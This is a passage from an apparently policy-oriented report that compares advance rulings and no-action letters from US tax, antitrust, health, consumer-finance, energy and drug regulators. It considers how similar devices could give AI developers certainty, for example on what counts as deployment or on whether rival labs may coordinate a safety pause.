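The IRS also refuses some requests for reasons that have little to do with facts. It won't rule on hypothetical situations or alternative versions of a plan, whereas CFTC staff accept alternatives. The IRS ordinarily won't rule on an issue it is already examining in the taxpayer's earlier returns, or tell a trade association how the law applies to its members. It may also refuse because it lacks staff, but it must then treat other taxpayers who ask about the same issue consistently.

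The IRS generally won't issue a "comfort" ruling, which answers a question that published law already settles, except for some corporate transactions. It also generally won't rule on an issue that it can't readily resolve without first writing a regulation. Between these two cases, it may rule if the answer is reasonably certain, or if it decides that a ruling would serve tax administration despite the doubt. Under a new AI statute with no regulations, an official could refuse many questions on the ground that a general rule should come first.

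### What protects a taxpayer that relies on a ruling

The IRS says a taxpayer "ordinarily may rely" on its own ruling. Other taxpayers may not, although a company's shareholders can rely on its ruling for directly related items on their own returns. When examiners later look at the return, they check whether it reflects the ruling, whether the taxpayer described the controlling facts accurately, whether it carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. If all is in order, they should apply the ruling. Examiners may check the facts, as SEC enforcement staff do, but if they think the ruling itself is wrong, they must refer the matter to the lawyers in the Chief Counsel's office rather than reopen the legal question themselves.

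The IRS can revoke a ruling if it was wrong or no longer matches the agency's "current views". A new statute, tax treaty, Supreme Court decision, final or temporary regulation, or notice in the agency's weekly bulletin can also end a ruling. A proposed regulation has no effect.

When the IRS revokes a private letter ruling, the revocation applies to every open tax year, meaning any year for which the deadline for assessing more tax hasn't passed, unless the IRS chooses to limit it. Section 7805(b) of the tax code gives the agency this choice but doesn't set criteria for making it, so the agency sets them in its revenue procedure.

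The IRS will revoke a ruling retroactively if any one of these conditions is met:

1. The taxpayer misstated or left out controlling facts.
2. The facts at the time of the transaction were materially different from the controlling facts on which the IRS based the ruling.
3. The ruling covers a continuing activity or a series of actions, and the controlling facts changed along the way.

If it revokes for any other reason, it generally won't do so retroactively, provided that all of the following are true:

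1. The applicable law hasn't changed.
2. The IRS originally issued the ruling for a proposed transaction.
3. The taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith, and retroactive revocation would harm it.

A taxpayer should get the ruling before acting. Someone who completed a transaction before the ruling arrived did not rely on it, so the IRS doesn't protect that transaction if it later changes its position. If a ruling covers a continuing activity, the IRS ordinarily protects what the taxpayer did between the ruling and its revocation. A taxpayer threatened with retroactive revocation can ask the IRS to limit it and is entitled to a conference on the request.

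A private letter ruling comes close to binding the IRS to its interpretation for past conduct, though the qualifiers "generally" and "ordinarily" leave the agency some room. The IRS may still abandon that interpretation for future conduct, even if the facts stay the same.

Suppose a state regulator adopted these rules and told a developer that paid early access was not deployment. If the regulator changed its mind a year later, the developer would not be liable for the access it had already sold but would have to treat new access as deployment. If the developer had instead released a model's weights for anyone to download, it could not take them back, so prospective revocation would fully protect the developer but do nothing for the public.

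### Two revocations

In letter 202619016, dated 4 February 2026, the IRS (2026) withdrew a ruling it had given an unnamed taxpayer on 6 June 2019. The earlier ruling concerned whether a change of accounting method could produce additional investment tax credits, which reduce a company's tax bill when it makes certain investments.

The IRS first cited its power to revoke a ruling that is wrong or out of line with its current views. It then set out the three conditions for not applying a revocation to the taxpayer retroactively. The only reason it gave for the revocation was that it "is reconsidering its position", and it concluded that the revocation "will not be applied retroactively".

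The taxpayer therefore had the benefit of the 2019 ruling for about six years and eight months, and the IRS won't use the revocation to undo that. From now on, the taxpayer has no ruling, and the IRS didn't say what was wrong with the old one or what its new position will be. It also didn't explain how the taxpayer met each of the three conditions. The letter is good evidence that the IRS follows its rule on prospective revocation, but it would be less reassuring to a company planning a ten-year investment.

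A 2019 revocation was much worse for the taxpayer. In 2016, the IRS had allowed a taxpayer extra time to make a tax election, relying on a statement that no affected return was under examination, before the agency's appeals office or in court. But the taxpayer's return for the affected year was already in dispute, and the Tax Court later entered a decision settling the case. The IRS (2019) revoked the ruling retroactively and declined to use its discretion to soften the result, though it allowed the taxpayer to file a new request.

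The false statement in that case was about a pending dispute, not the merits of the election. An AI developer could lose a ruling in the same way if it described its model accurately but did not mention that the attorney general was already investigating it.

### Ruling on one issue at a time

In May 2026 the IRS brought back "significant-issue" rulings, which it had ended in 2024. Each one covers a single legal question within a company reorganisation or a spin-off, in which a company typically gives the shares of a subsidiary to its shareholders. These transactions can be free of immediate tax, but only if they meet many requirements. Apart from these rulings, the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on just one part of a larger transaction.

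The IRS has repeatedly changed whether it rules on a whole transaction or only on particular issues within it. *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) recounts that in 2001 the agency would rule on many reorganisations only if they raised a significant issue, but would then rule on the entire transaction. In 2009 it began a trial of single-issue rulings for spin-offs. From 2013 it ruled only on significant issues, and in 2017 it started ruling on whole spin-offs again. It dropped single-issue rulings in 2024, then revived them after taxpayers and their advisers complained about how long rulings took and how much each one had to cover.

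To qualify, an issue must be "germane and specific", as Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Will Restart ‘Significant-Issue’ Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026) notes. An issue is germane if the IRS must resolve it to determine some element of the transaction's tax treatment, and specific if the taxpayer has stated it as narrowly as possible. It must also be a legal issue that existing authorities don't settle, and the taxpayer must explain why they don't.

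The taxpayer must also describe the rest of the transaction and declare that, to the best of its knowledge, the transaction meets the other requirements of the relevant section. The IRS states in the ruling that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences or on any step it hasn't addressed. It also reserves the right to rule on other parts of the transaction, including against the taxpayer, so a company can't always limit the IRS to the question it asked.

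A developer could similarly ask an AI regulator whether ten paying customers count as "third parties", without asking it to approve the model. The regulator would answer this more quickly than it would judge the entire release. But the company might present a ruling on one term as official approval of the model's safety, so the regulator's statement that it expresses no opinion on anything else would matter even more than it does in tax.

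### Closing agreements

A taxpayer that wants more certainty than a ruling offers can ask for a closing agreement, a contract with the IRS that settles a specific issue or liability. Under section 7121 of the tax code, the agreement is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact, so the IRS cannot undo it just because its views change.

A taxpayer may request a closing agreement together with a letter ruling or instead of one. The IRS says it may enter into a closing agreement when closing a matter permanently is advantageous, or when the taxpayer has good reasons and the agreement won't harm the government's interests. Sometimes the IRS requires a closing agreement before it will issue a ruling. If more than 25 taxpayers face an identical issue, one of them can sign a "mass" agreement on behalf of the rest.

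This kind of agreement is the closest thing in American tax practice to a binding reading, and it has a clear basis in statute. Finality suits a dispute over how much tax a company owes, because the worst result for the government is lost revenue. A final agreement would be a poor way to settle whether an AI model's safeguards are sufficient. If researchers found a new way around them a month later, the developer would have misrepresented nothing, and the regulator would still be bound by its agreement. A permanent answer is easier to defend on the definition question, because the meaning of a word doesn't depend on what attackers discover next.

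### Advance pricing agreements

An advance pricing agreement deals with facts that both sides expect to change. Companies in the same international group often sell goods and services to one another, and they can shift profits to a low-tax country by choosing the price. Tax law therefore requires an arm's-length price, roughly what independent companies would have agreed to. Nobody can calculate prices years in advance, so the company and the IRS agree on a method for testing them. In a bilateral agreement, the other country's tax authority also agrees to the method.

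The IRS's *Bulletin No. 2026–16* (2026) includes a model agreement. One common method uses the operating margin (operating profit divided by sales) of one company in the group. The parties agree on a range of acceptable margins, usually based on the results of comparable independent businesses. If the company's margin is within the range, it reports its actual result. If not, it adjusts the result to the median of the range.

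Suppose an American distributor has an agreed operating margin range of 2% to 5%, with a median of 3.5%. In a year with $100 million of sales and $4 million of operating profit, its margin is 4%, and it makes no adjustment. If its profit on the same sales falls to $1 million, its 1% margin is below the range, and it must adjust its operating profit for tax purposes to the median, $3.5 million. Neither side has to renegotiate, because the method already covers bad years.

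The method depends on conditions called "critical assumptions". In the model agreement, the company's business activities, risks, assets and accounting methods must stay materially the same as described in its request. A change in business results alone doesn't count as a material change. If a critical assumption fails, the IRS cancels the agreement unless the parties agree to revise it.

The company reports every year, again under penalty of perjury. It must identify material changes in its business, any critical assumption that has failed and any important information in its request that turned out to be false. It also sends its financial statements and, under the model agreement's standard wording, an independent accountant's opinion on them. The IRS can audit the figures and check that the company has kept to the terms, but it won't reconsider the method.

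Companies value this arrangement enough to wait years for it. The table gives the IRS's 2025 figures, with 2024 figures from Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Releases APA Report Showing Increase in APA Applications*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications filed | 169 | 178 |
| Agreements signed | 142 | 110 |
| Median time to complete | 33.5 months | 41.6 months |

At the end of 2025, 622 applications for advance pricing agreements (APAs) were pending, which would take more than five years to clear at that year's pace. The IRS had 108 people working on them, including 30 economists. EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026) suggested that cuts to staff and budgets had reduced the number of agreements signed. Negotiating with foreign governments explains only part of the delay, since agreements with the IRS alone took a median of 37.2 months.

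The average agreement signed in 2025 runs for six years. Because signing takes so long, the parties often extend a requested five-year term so that enough of it remains after signing. They can also apply the method to earlier years, as 23% of the 2025 agreements did. This works for tax because a company can correct an old bill with a payment. An AI developer that waited three and a half years for an answer would probably have replaced the model several times, and no later adjustment could undo harm the model had caused in the meantime.

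The agreements seem to last. Since 1991, the IRS has revoked or cancelled only 11 of the 2,676 signed, or about 0.4%. This may be because companies' businesses rarely change enough to break the assumptions, or because the parties revise the agreement when that happens. It may also be because the IRS seldom examines the annual reports closely.

A pricing agreement has a clear advantage over a letter ruling for an activity that keeps changing. If the controlling facts change during a continuing activity, the IRS can revoke a letter ruling retroactively, and the taxpayer is responsible for noticing the change. In a pricing agreement, the parties decide beforehand which changes the method will accommodate and which will end the agreement, and the company must check for those changes when it prepares its annual report.

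This approach would suit the classification question of whether further training has "substantially modified" a model. A developer and a regulator could agree on a set of capability tests and how large a rise in scores would require a new transparency report. Small updates would then not need a new ruling. The critical assumptions might be that the model has gained no new tools and that the tests still measure what they did when the parties chose them. The developer would have to report after each major update, because it may change its model many times a year.

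Setting the threshold would be harder for AI than for tax. The IRS and the company can use commercial databases of what thousands of independent businesses earned, but an AI regulator would have far less evidence for deciding how large a rise in a test score is "substantial".

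## What protection do antitrust, health-care, consumer-finance and derivatives regulators give in advance?

The SEC and the IRS mostly answer questions about one company's plans. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department often gets requests from several companies that want to act together, so its letters have come up in the debate over slowing AI development.

The Justice Department has no authority to give private companies advisory opinions, but for decades it has been willing to review a plan and state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* contains the governing regulation, 28 CFR 50.6, and traces the practice to "railroad releases", in which the Antitrust Division agreed not to start a criminal case.

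### What the Justice Department asks for and what it gives

The division considers only proposed conduct and may refuse any request. The companies must disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of their written agreements and details of any oral ones. The division also makes its own inquiries where it thinks appropriate, whereas SEC staff work mainly from the requester's account.

Most requests concern joint ventures or exchanges of business information. The Justice Department's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what companies can send at the start to speed up the reply. For an information exchange, the list includes

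- a sample of all the information that the companies will exchange
- the safeguards that stop competitors from learning about individual firms
- the market position of firms that will stay outside the exchange
- the ten largest customers in the market, with an estimate of what each buys in a year
- every document about whether the exchange is legal or how it would affect competition.

For a joint venture, the department also asks for the participants' own business plans from the previous two years for any product the venture will offer. Two AI developers that planned to share findings about dangerous capabilities would have to show the department samples of those findings. If they wanted to build and sell safety tools together, they might have to submit product plans as well.

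If the companies send all of this with their request, the department tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, but it calls this a target and not a deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice*, the division generally took three to six months when the programme was active.

An older Justice Department guide describes three usual replies to companies that ask about a plan. The Antitrust Division may write that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if the companies go ahead. After the second reply, the companies know little more than before, but the division has a record of their plan.

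In a favourable letter, the division writes that it has "no present intention" to challenge the plan. It used this phrase in January 2013 about a joint venture between a fuel company and an aviation company. The venture would have made them the only provider of flight support services at an airport in Connecticut, but the division saw no sign that it would harm competition.

The word "present" limits the promise to the date of the letter. The division remains "completely free" to sue later if it decides that the public interest requires it. In the regulation, the department says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had said it didn't intend to challenge, provided the requester had disclosed everything, but it makes no similar statement about civil cases. The IRS generally promises that a change of mind will affect only future conduct, but the department doesn't.

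The letter benefits only the companies that join the request. If three AI developers obtained one for a joint testing scheme and a fourth joined the scheme later, the letter wouldn't cover the fourth.

Requesters may withdraw at any time, but the division can keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes", so a company that asks about a doubtful plan is giving evidence to the same office that might sue it.

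### Five quiet years and a restart

The division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year. From 2009 to 2019 it received fewer than five requests a year. In 2020 it issued nine letters, as companies sought clarity at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The programme was then little used under the Biden administration.

Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced the restart on 8 July 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Morrison Foerster reports that she gave companies an "open invitation" to ask about their plans. The prepared text of her speech, *The Innovation Dance*, is about patents and doesn't mention the letters, so she presumably made the offer in the discussion that *America's Competitive Edge* (Hudson Institute, 2026) advertised for the same event.

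The division has apparently not announced a new letter since then. Its first reported action after the restart was to withdraw a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. In that letter, the division said it had "no current intention" of suing to stop the firm from operating. The division understood then that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance, not on how companies ran their businesses.

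On 5 August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew the letter because ISS now also sells consulting services to companies. The department added that ISS and one competitor together control more than 90% of the market.

Gerking, Folio and colleagues point out in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* that the withdrawal was neither an enforcement action nor a finding that ISS had broken the law. They warn other companies that the division can withdraw a letter "with little to no warning".

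The withdrawal is not obviously unfair, because the letter had lasted 39 years and the firm's business had outgrown the description in it. But in December 2025 the president had ordered several agencies, including the Justice Department, to examine firms like ISS, which may have affected the timing. An AI developer with a letter would have to consider whether the letter would survive a political change.

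Morrison Foerster expects that staff shortages could delay the programme's replies beyond six months. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, though an agreement with its rivals would probably outlast any one model.

### Could rival AI developers use a letter to cooperate?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. An agreement to limit output is a classic example.

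A joint pause in AI development looks much like an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone found a way to reduce the danger.

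How risky this is under antitrust law depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could treat it as a per se violation.

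Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

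Companies can also cooperate without limiting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. An article in ProMarket suggested a business review letter for a coalition of companies using AI for cyber defence, partly to ensure the coalition didn't become a front for a cartel. Such cooperation is closer to the joint ventures and information exchanges that the division is used to reviewing.

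Some people would prefer general guidance that any developer could use. In its final weeks, the previous administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, asked the public whether to issue new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour describes conduct that the agencies will treat as lawful.

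On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down together and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

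By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the idea, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse".

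Antitrust officials had expressed similar doubts before the September dispute. PYMNTS reported that an assistant attorney general rejected the argument that AI companies deserve lenient treatment because they matter to national security. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the antitrust division's acting head, told a conference that his staff talked about AI collaboration "every single day". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he wanted to crack down on unlawful cooperation but was open to "creative solutions".

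Most of these objections are to an exemption, which would change the law for AI companies, as a business review letter would not. Officials who oppose an exemption could, without contradicting themselves, grant a letter for a narrow testing scheme or use a letter to warn the companies against proceeding.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One wanted "prompt (!) responses" to requests for business review letters or FTC opinions. Another thought a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

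One expert objected to letting officials weigh lost competition against greater safety, saying they lack both the authority and the expertise. The Supreme Court's decision about the engineers may also forbid it. If the division took that view, it could approve a scheme that barely affected competition, but not one that harmed competition, even if the scheme might prevent a catastrophe. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers don't necessarily represent the profession.

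No AI developer is known to have asked for a business review letter, but one could have asked privately, because the Justice Department's Antitrust Division publishes requests only when it acts on them.

Even a favourable letter would settle only an antitrust question. Suppose two developers agreed to pause whenever either had a model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level. The division could write that it didn't intend to challenge the agreement, but it wouldn't decide whether a model had reached that level if it could exploit some kinds of software flaw but not those of "all severity levels". Under the regulation, a business review letter also doesn't indicate the department's views on the issues before any other agency that must approve the conduct.

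A developer that wants to know what its own safety commitment means usually has no antitrust question, because it isn't making an agreement with a competitor.

### FTC opinions: who signs matters

Only one agency, the FTC or the Justice Department, answers a given antitrust question. When either receives a request, it first clears the matter with the other, as the Justice Department explained in 2008. The FTC also acts against deceptive business practices, so a company could in principle ask it about a public claim that a model is safe.

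Under the FTC's rules, the commissioners may give an advisory opinion on a substantial or new question that no clear precedent settles, or on a subject of significant public interest. Staff may give opinions on other requests. Both decline hypothetical questions and ordinarily won't answer questions that would require extensive investigation or testing. The last restriction would probably rule out most questions about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

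An opinion from the FTC's commissioners gives more protection than most of the letters discussed so far. The FTC can revoke the opinion, but it promises not to take action over anything the requester did in good faith while the opinion was in force. The requester must have presented all the relevant facts accurately, and must stop the conduct promptly when it learns of the revocation.

A staff opinion doesn't come with this promise. The Commission may withdraw the advice and, where appropriate, bring a case. In 2016, for example, FTC staff reversed advice they had given in 2009 on telemarketing calls that use recorded audio clips. A developer that received a favorable letter from the FTC would need to check whether the Commission or its staff issued it before relying on it.

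### The health inspector general's binding opinions

Congress went further for health care. American law makes it a crime to pay for the referral of patients covered by federal health programmes such as Medicare. The prohibition is so broad that it can apply to ordinary discounts and charitable gifts. In 1996 Congress therefore required the Department of Health and Human Services to give advisory opinions on the law, which its inspector general issues.

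The statute makes each opinion binding on the health secretary and whoever requested it, and nobody else may rely on it. Congress also barred prosecutors from using a company's failure to ask for an opinion as evidence that it intended to break the law. SEC investigators, by contrast, used to ask why there was no no-action letter on file for a doubtful share sale.

The inspector general must answer within 60 days of accepting a request, not counting time the office spends waiting for information. Requesters pay the department's cost of preparing the opinion. They must certify that their facts are true and, if the arrangement hasn't begun, that they intend to go ahead with it.

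Whether a payment is an illegal kickback depends partly on the payer's intent, which an official can't establish from a letter. The inspector general therefore often writes that an arrangement could break the law if the parties had the wrong intent, but that the office won't impose penalties because the risk of abuse is low. This protects the requester without requiring the office to determine intent. A regulator could apply the "primary purpose" test for AI deployment in much the same way, by looking at the price, the number of customers and the limits on their use.

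Although Congress designed the system to be binding, it barred the inspector general from deciding whether somebody paid fair market value for something or whether a person is a genuine employee for tax purposes.

The binding effect also depends on the requester's honesty. In 2006 the inspector general gave a favourable opinion to Caring Voice Coalition, a charity that used donations from drug companies to help patients pay for medicines. The charity had certified that donors would not receive data linking their gifts to the use of their own products.

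In November 2017 the inspector general concluded that the charity had given donors such data and let them influence how it defined its disease funds. The office rescinded the opinion back to the date it was issued. When the office withdraws an opinion for other reasons, the withdrawal normally applies only to the future, and the office doesn't pursue a requester that relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct it covered.

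### The Upstart letter

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, has dealt with a case closer to AI. Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to help decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Its model considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit scores and income. Education and work history can help predict whether a young person with little credit history will repay a loan. But they can also be related to race, so using them might break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending.

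In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff gave Upstart their first no-action letter. They wrote that they had no present intention to recommend enforcement or supervisory action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter was for three years and didn't bind the bureau.

In return, Upstart had to follow a plan for testing its model and report the results regularly. It compared its lending decisions with those of a hypothetical model that used only traditional information and no machine learning. It also had to check whether its model produced larger gaps between racial or ethnic groups, men and women, or age groups. If it did, Upstart had to examine whether applicants with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

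The bureau published some of the results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. The improvement appeared in every racial, ethnic and sex group Upstart tested. Applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, were approved about twice as often. The bureau reported no disparities that required further analysis under the plan.

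These figures are encouraging, but Upstart produced them itself, and the size of the improvement depended on how it built the traditional model. Approving more applicants from every group also doesn't prove that the model treated the groups fairly. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted applications that were identical except for the college. It reported that Upstart offered a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, a more expensive loan than it offered a graduate of New York University. Later that year Upstart agreed to let an outside law firm review its lending for discrimination.

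The bureau gave Upstart a second three-year letter in November 2020, but it lasted only until June 2022. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau needed time to review them. Upstart chose to change the model rather than keep the letter, so it asked the bureau to end the letter early. The bureau agreed without finding that the company had done anything wrong.

For AI developers, the way the letter ended may matter more than the lending results. A letter about a model is useful only while the model stays close to the one officials reviewed. A frontier developer will probably change its models even more often than a lender does, and delaying an update for months could hurt it more than losing the letter. The parties to an advance pricing agreement avoid some of this problem by agreeing beforehand which changes to allow.

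In September 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cancelled its policy on no-action letters. It concluded that the policy had not encouraged innovation that benefited consumers, and complained that some companies had publicly overstated what the bureau had given them. It adopted a new policy in January 2025, shortly before the administration changed. The new administration then tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, so a company can't count on getting an answer.

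### Derivatives and energy regulators

Of the CFTC's three kinds of letter, only the exemptive letter binds the Commission, and people other than the named beneficiary are protected only by the interpretive letter. An AI developer that wanted to settle the meaning of "deployment" for the whole industry would want something like the interpretive letter, while one that only wanted to launch a model next month might prefer an exemptive letter.

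In 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and gas markets, copied the no-action letters of the SEC and the CFTC. Its circumstances were similar to those of an AI regulator today. Energy companies had complained that new rules on market behaviour were vague, and Congress had just raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per day per violation. An order in the Federal Register (2005) let companies ask FERC's general counsel whether staff would recommend enforcement against a particular plan.

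FERC set up this process just over three months after the new penalties. It didn't need to consult the public first, because a staff letter doesn't change anyone's legal rights. It first limited the process to the rules that companies found hardest to interpret, and planned to add others as it gained experience. Staff may attach conditions to a favourable answer, and can keep a sensitive plan confidential for up to 120 days after replying.

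| Device | Legal force | Time to answer | Fee | Who may rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | States present intention only | Three to six months when active | None in the regulation | Companies that joined the request |
| FTC opinion signed by the commissioners | Protects good-faith reliance until revoked | No deadline | None | The requester |
| FTC staff opinion | Commission may withdraw it and sue | No deadline | None | The requester, at its own risk |
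| Health inspector general's opinion | Binds the health secretary and the requester | 60 days, with pauses | Cost of preparing it | The requester |
| CFPB letter to Upstart (2017) | Did not bind the bureau | No deadline | None | Upstart |
| CFTC exemptive letter | Binds the Commission and staff | No deadline | None | The beneficiary |
| CFTC no-action letter | Binds the issuing office | No deadline | None | The beneficiary |
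| CFTC interpretive letter | Binds the issuing office | No deadline | None | The beneficiary and others |
| FERC no-action letter | Does not bind the Commission | At staff's discretion | None at the start | Not specified in the 2005 order |

FERC's staff letters don't bind the Commission, and a company can't ask a court to review one. But FERC pointed out in the same order that anyone who wanted a binding answer about a proposed transaction could petition the Commission for a declaratory order. An energy company can therefore choose between asking staff for informal advice and asking the Commission for a binding answer.

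## Can a regulator settle a technical safety question in advance?

Most of the rulings and letters discussed so far apply a legal rule to facts that the requester can state. Drug, nuclear and medical-device regulators also make advance commitments on scientific questions, sometimes before anyone knows the result. They usually do this by agreeing on how to find the answer.

### The FDA's agreements on drug trials

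To get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. If a trial measures the wrong thing or recruits too few patients, the company may not find out until the FDA rejects its application years later.

Congress reduced this risk in 1997. Under section 505(b)(5) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of a trial that will provide the main evidence that a drug works. If the request is reasonable, the FDA must meet with the company. The agency calls this procedure a special protocol assessment, because a protocol is the written plan for a trial.

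FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a guide for companies, explains the steps. The company normally discusses the trial with FDA staff first. Then, before the trial begins, it must send a complete protocol, including a statistical plan, with specific questions for the reviewers.

The FDA aims to complete 90% of these reviews within 45 days. This target comes from its commitments under industry fee laws, not from section 505. If reviewers need outside experts, they may take up to another 45 days after consulting them. A company that submits unrequested changes during the review ordinarily has to start again.

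An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as which patients may enter, what dose they receive, which results the trial measures (its endpoints) and how the company will analyse the data. If the FDA doesn't agree, it gives its reasons. The company can revise the protocol or run the trial anyway, and the FDA will still consider the results.

Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division identifies a new "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's examples include

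- new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients
- a safety concern about the drug or others in its class
- a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease
- false or missing information in the request that undermines the trial's design.

The FDA is also no longer bound by the agreement if the company substantively changes the protocol without the agency's consent. Before withdrawing an agreement, the division head gives the company written reasons and offers a meeting. The company can appeal afterwards.

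The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, even if the company follows the protocol exactly. The FDA accepts in advance only that the trial is a sound way to find out whether the drug works. It decides whether the drug works once it has the results and the rest of the application.

### The Amarin case

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high triglycerides. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people whose triglycerides were still fairly high even though they already took statins, the standard cholesterol drugs.

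Doctors treat these patients mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Amarin would have needed a long trial to show that Vascepa prevents them, but its ANCHOR trial measured triglycerides over 12 weeks instead. Triglycerides served as a surrogate endpoint, something easy to measure that researchers expect to predict the result patients care about.

The FDA agreed to the design. It also required Amarin to enrol at least half the patients for a second trial, REDUCE-IT, before applying for approval. In that trial, Amarin would count heart attacks and other cardiovascular events directly. Amarin said this condition cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months, according to the judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (Engelmayer, 2015).

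| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | The FDA and Amarin agree on the design of ANCHOR |
| March 2010 | A trial of another drug, fenofibrate, finds no significant reduction in cardiovascular events |
| December 2011 | A trial of niacin finds no cardiovascular benefit |
| February 2013 | Amarin applies for approval of the new use |
| March 2013 | A much larger niacin trial, with 25,673 patients, also finds no benefit |
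| October 2013 | The FDA rescinds the agreement |
| April 2015 | The FDA refuses to approve the new use |
| December 2019 | The FDA approves Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk |

ANCHOR met every target in the agreement, and triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to the placebo group. But in the three trials of other drugs, triglycerides had also fallen, and patients on statins had gained no clear protection. Rosebraugh (2015), a senior FDA official, explains in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, that reviewers were no longer confident enough that lowering triglycerides would prevent heart attacks in these patients. The agency's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT was complete. The FDA rescinded the agreement 13 days later.

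Amarin appealed through three levels of the agency and lost each time. It argued that fenofibrate and niacin belonged to different drug classes from Vascepa and worked differently in the body. It also pointed to a Japanese trial in which patients who took Vascepa's active ingredient with a statin had 19% fewer major coronary events than patients who took only a statin.

The FDA had reasons to discount the Japanese result. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, the statin dose was low by American standards, and the strongest effect was on unstable angina, which is harder to judge objectively than a heart attack or a death. Triglycerides were only about 5% lower in the treated group, so something else may have produced the benefit. This was a good reason not to rely on triglycerides, but Vascepa might still have worked in some other way.

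The timing was hard on Amarin. When the two sides amended their agreement in May 2010, two months after the fenofibrate result, the FDA still accepted triglycerides as the endpoint. It withdrew from the agreement only after Amarin had finished the trial and applied for approval. But it didn't single Amarin out. In April 2015 it also withdrew its approval for using two rival drugs alongside statins, a use their makers had been able to promote for years.

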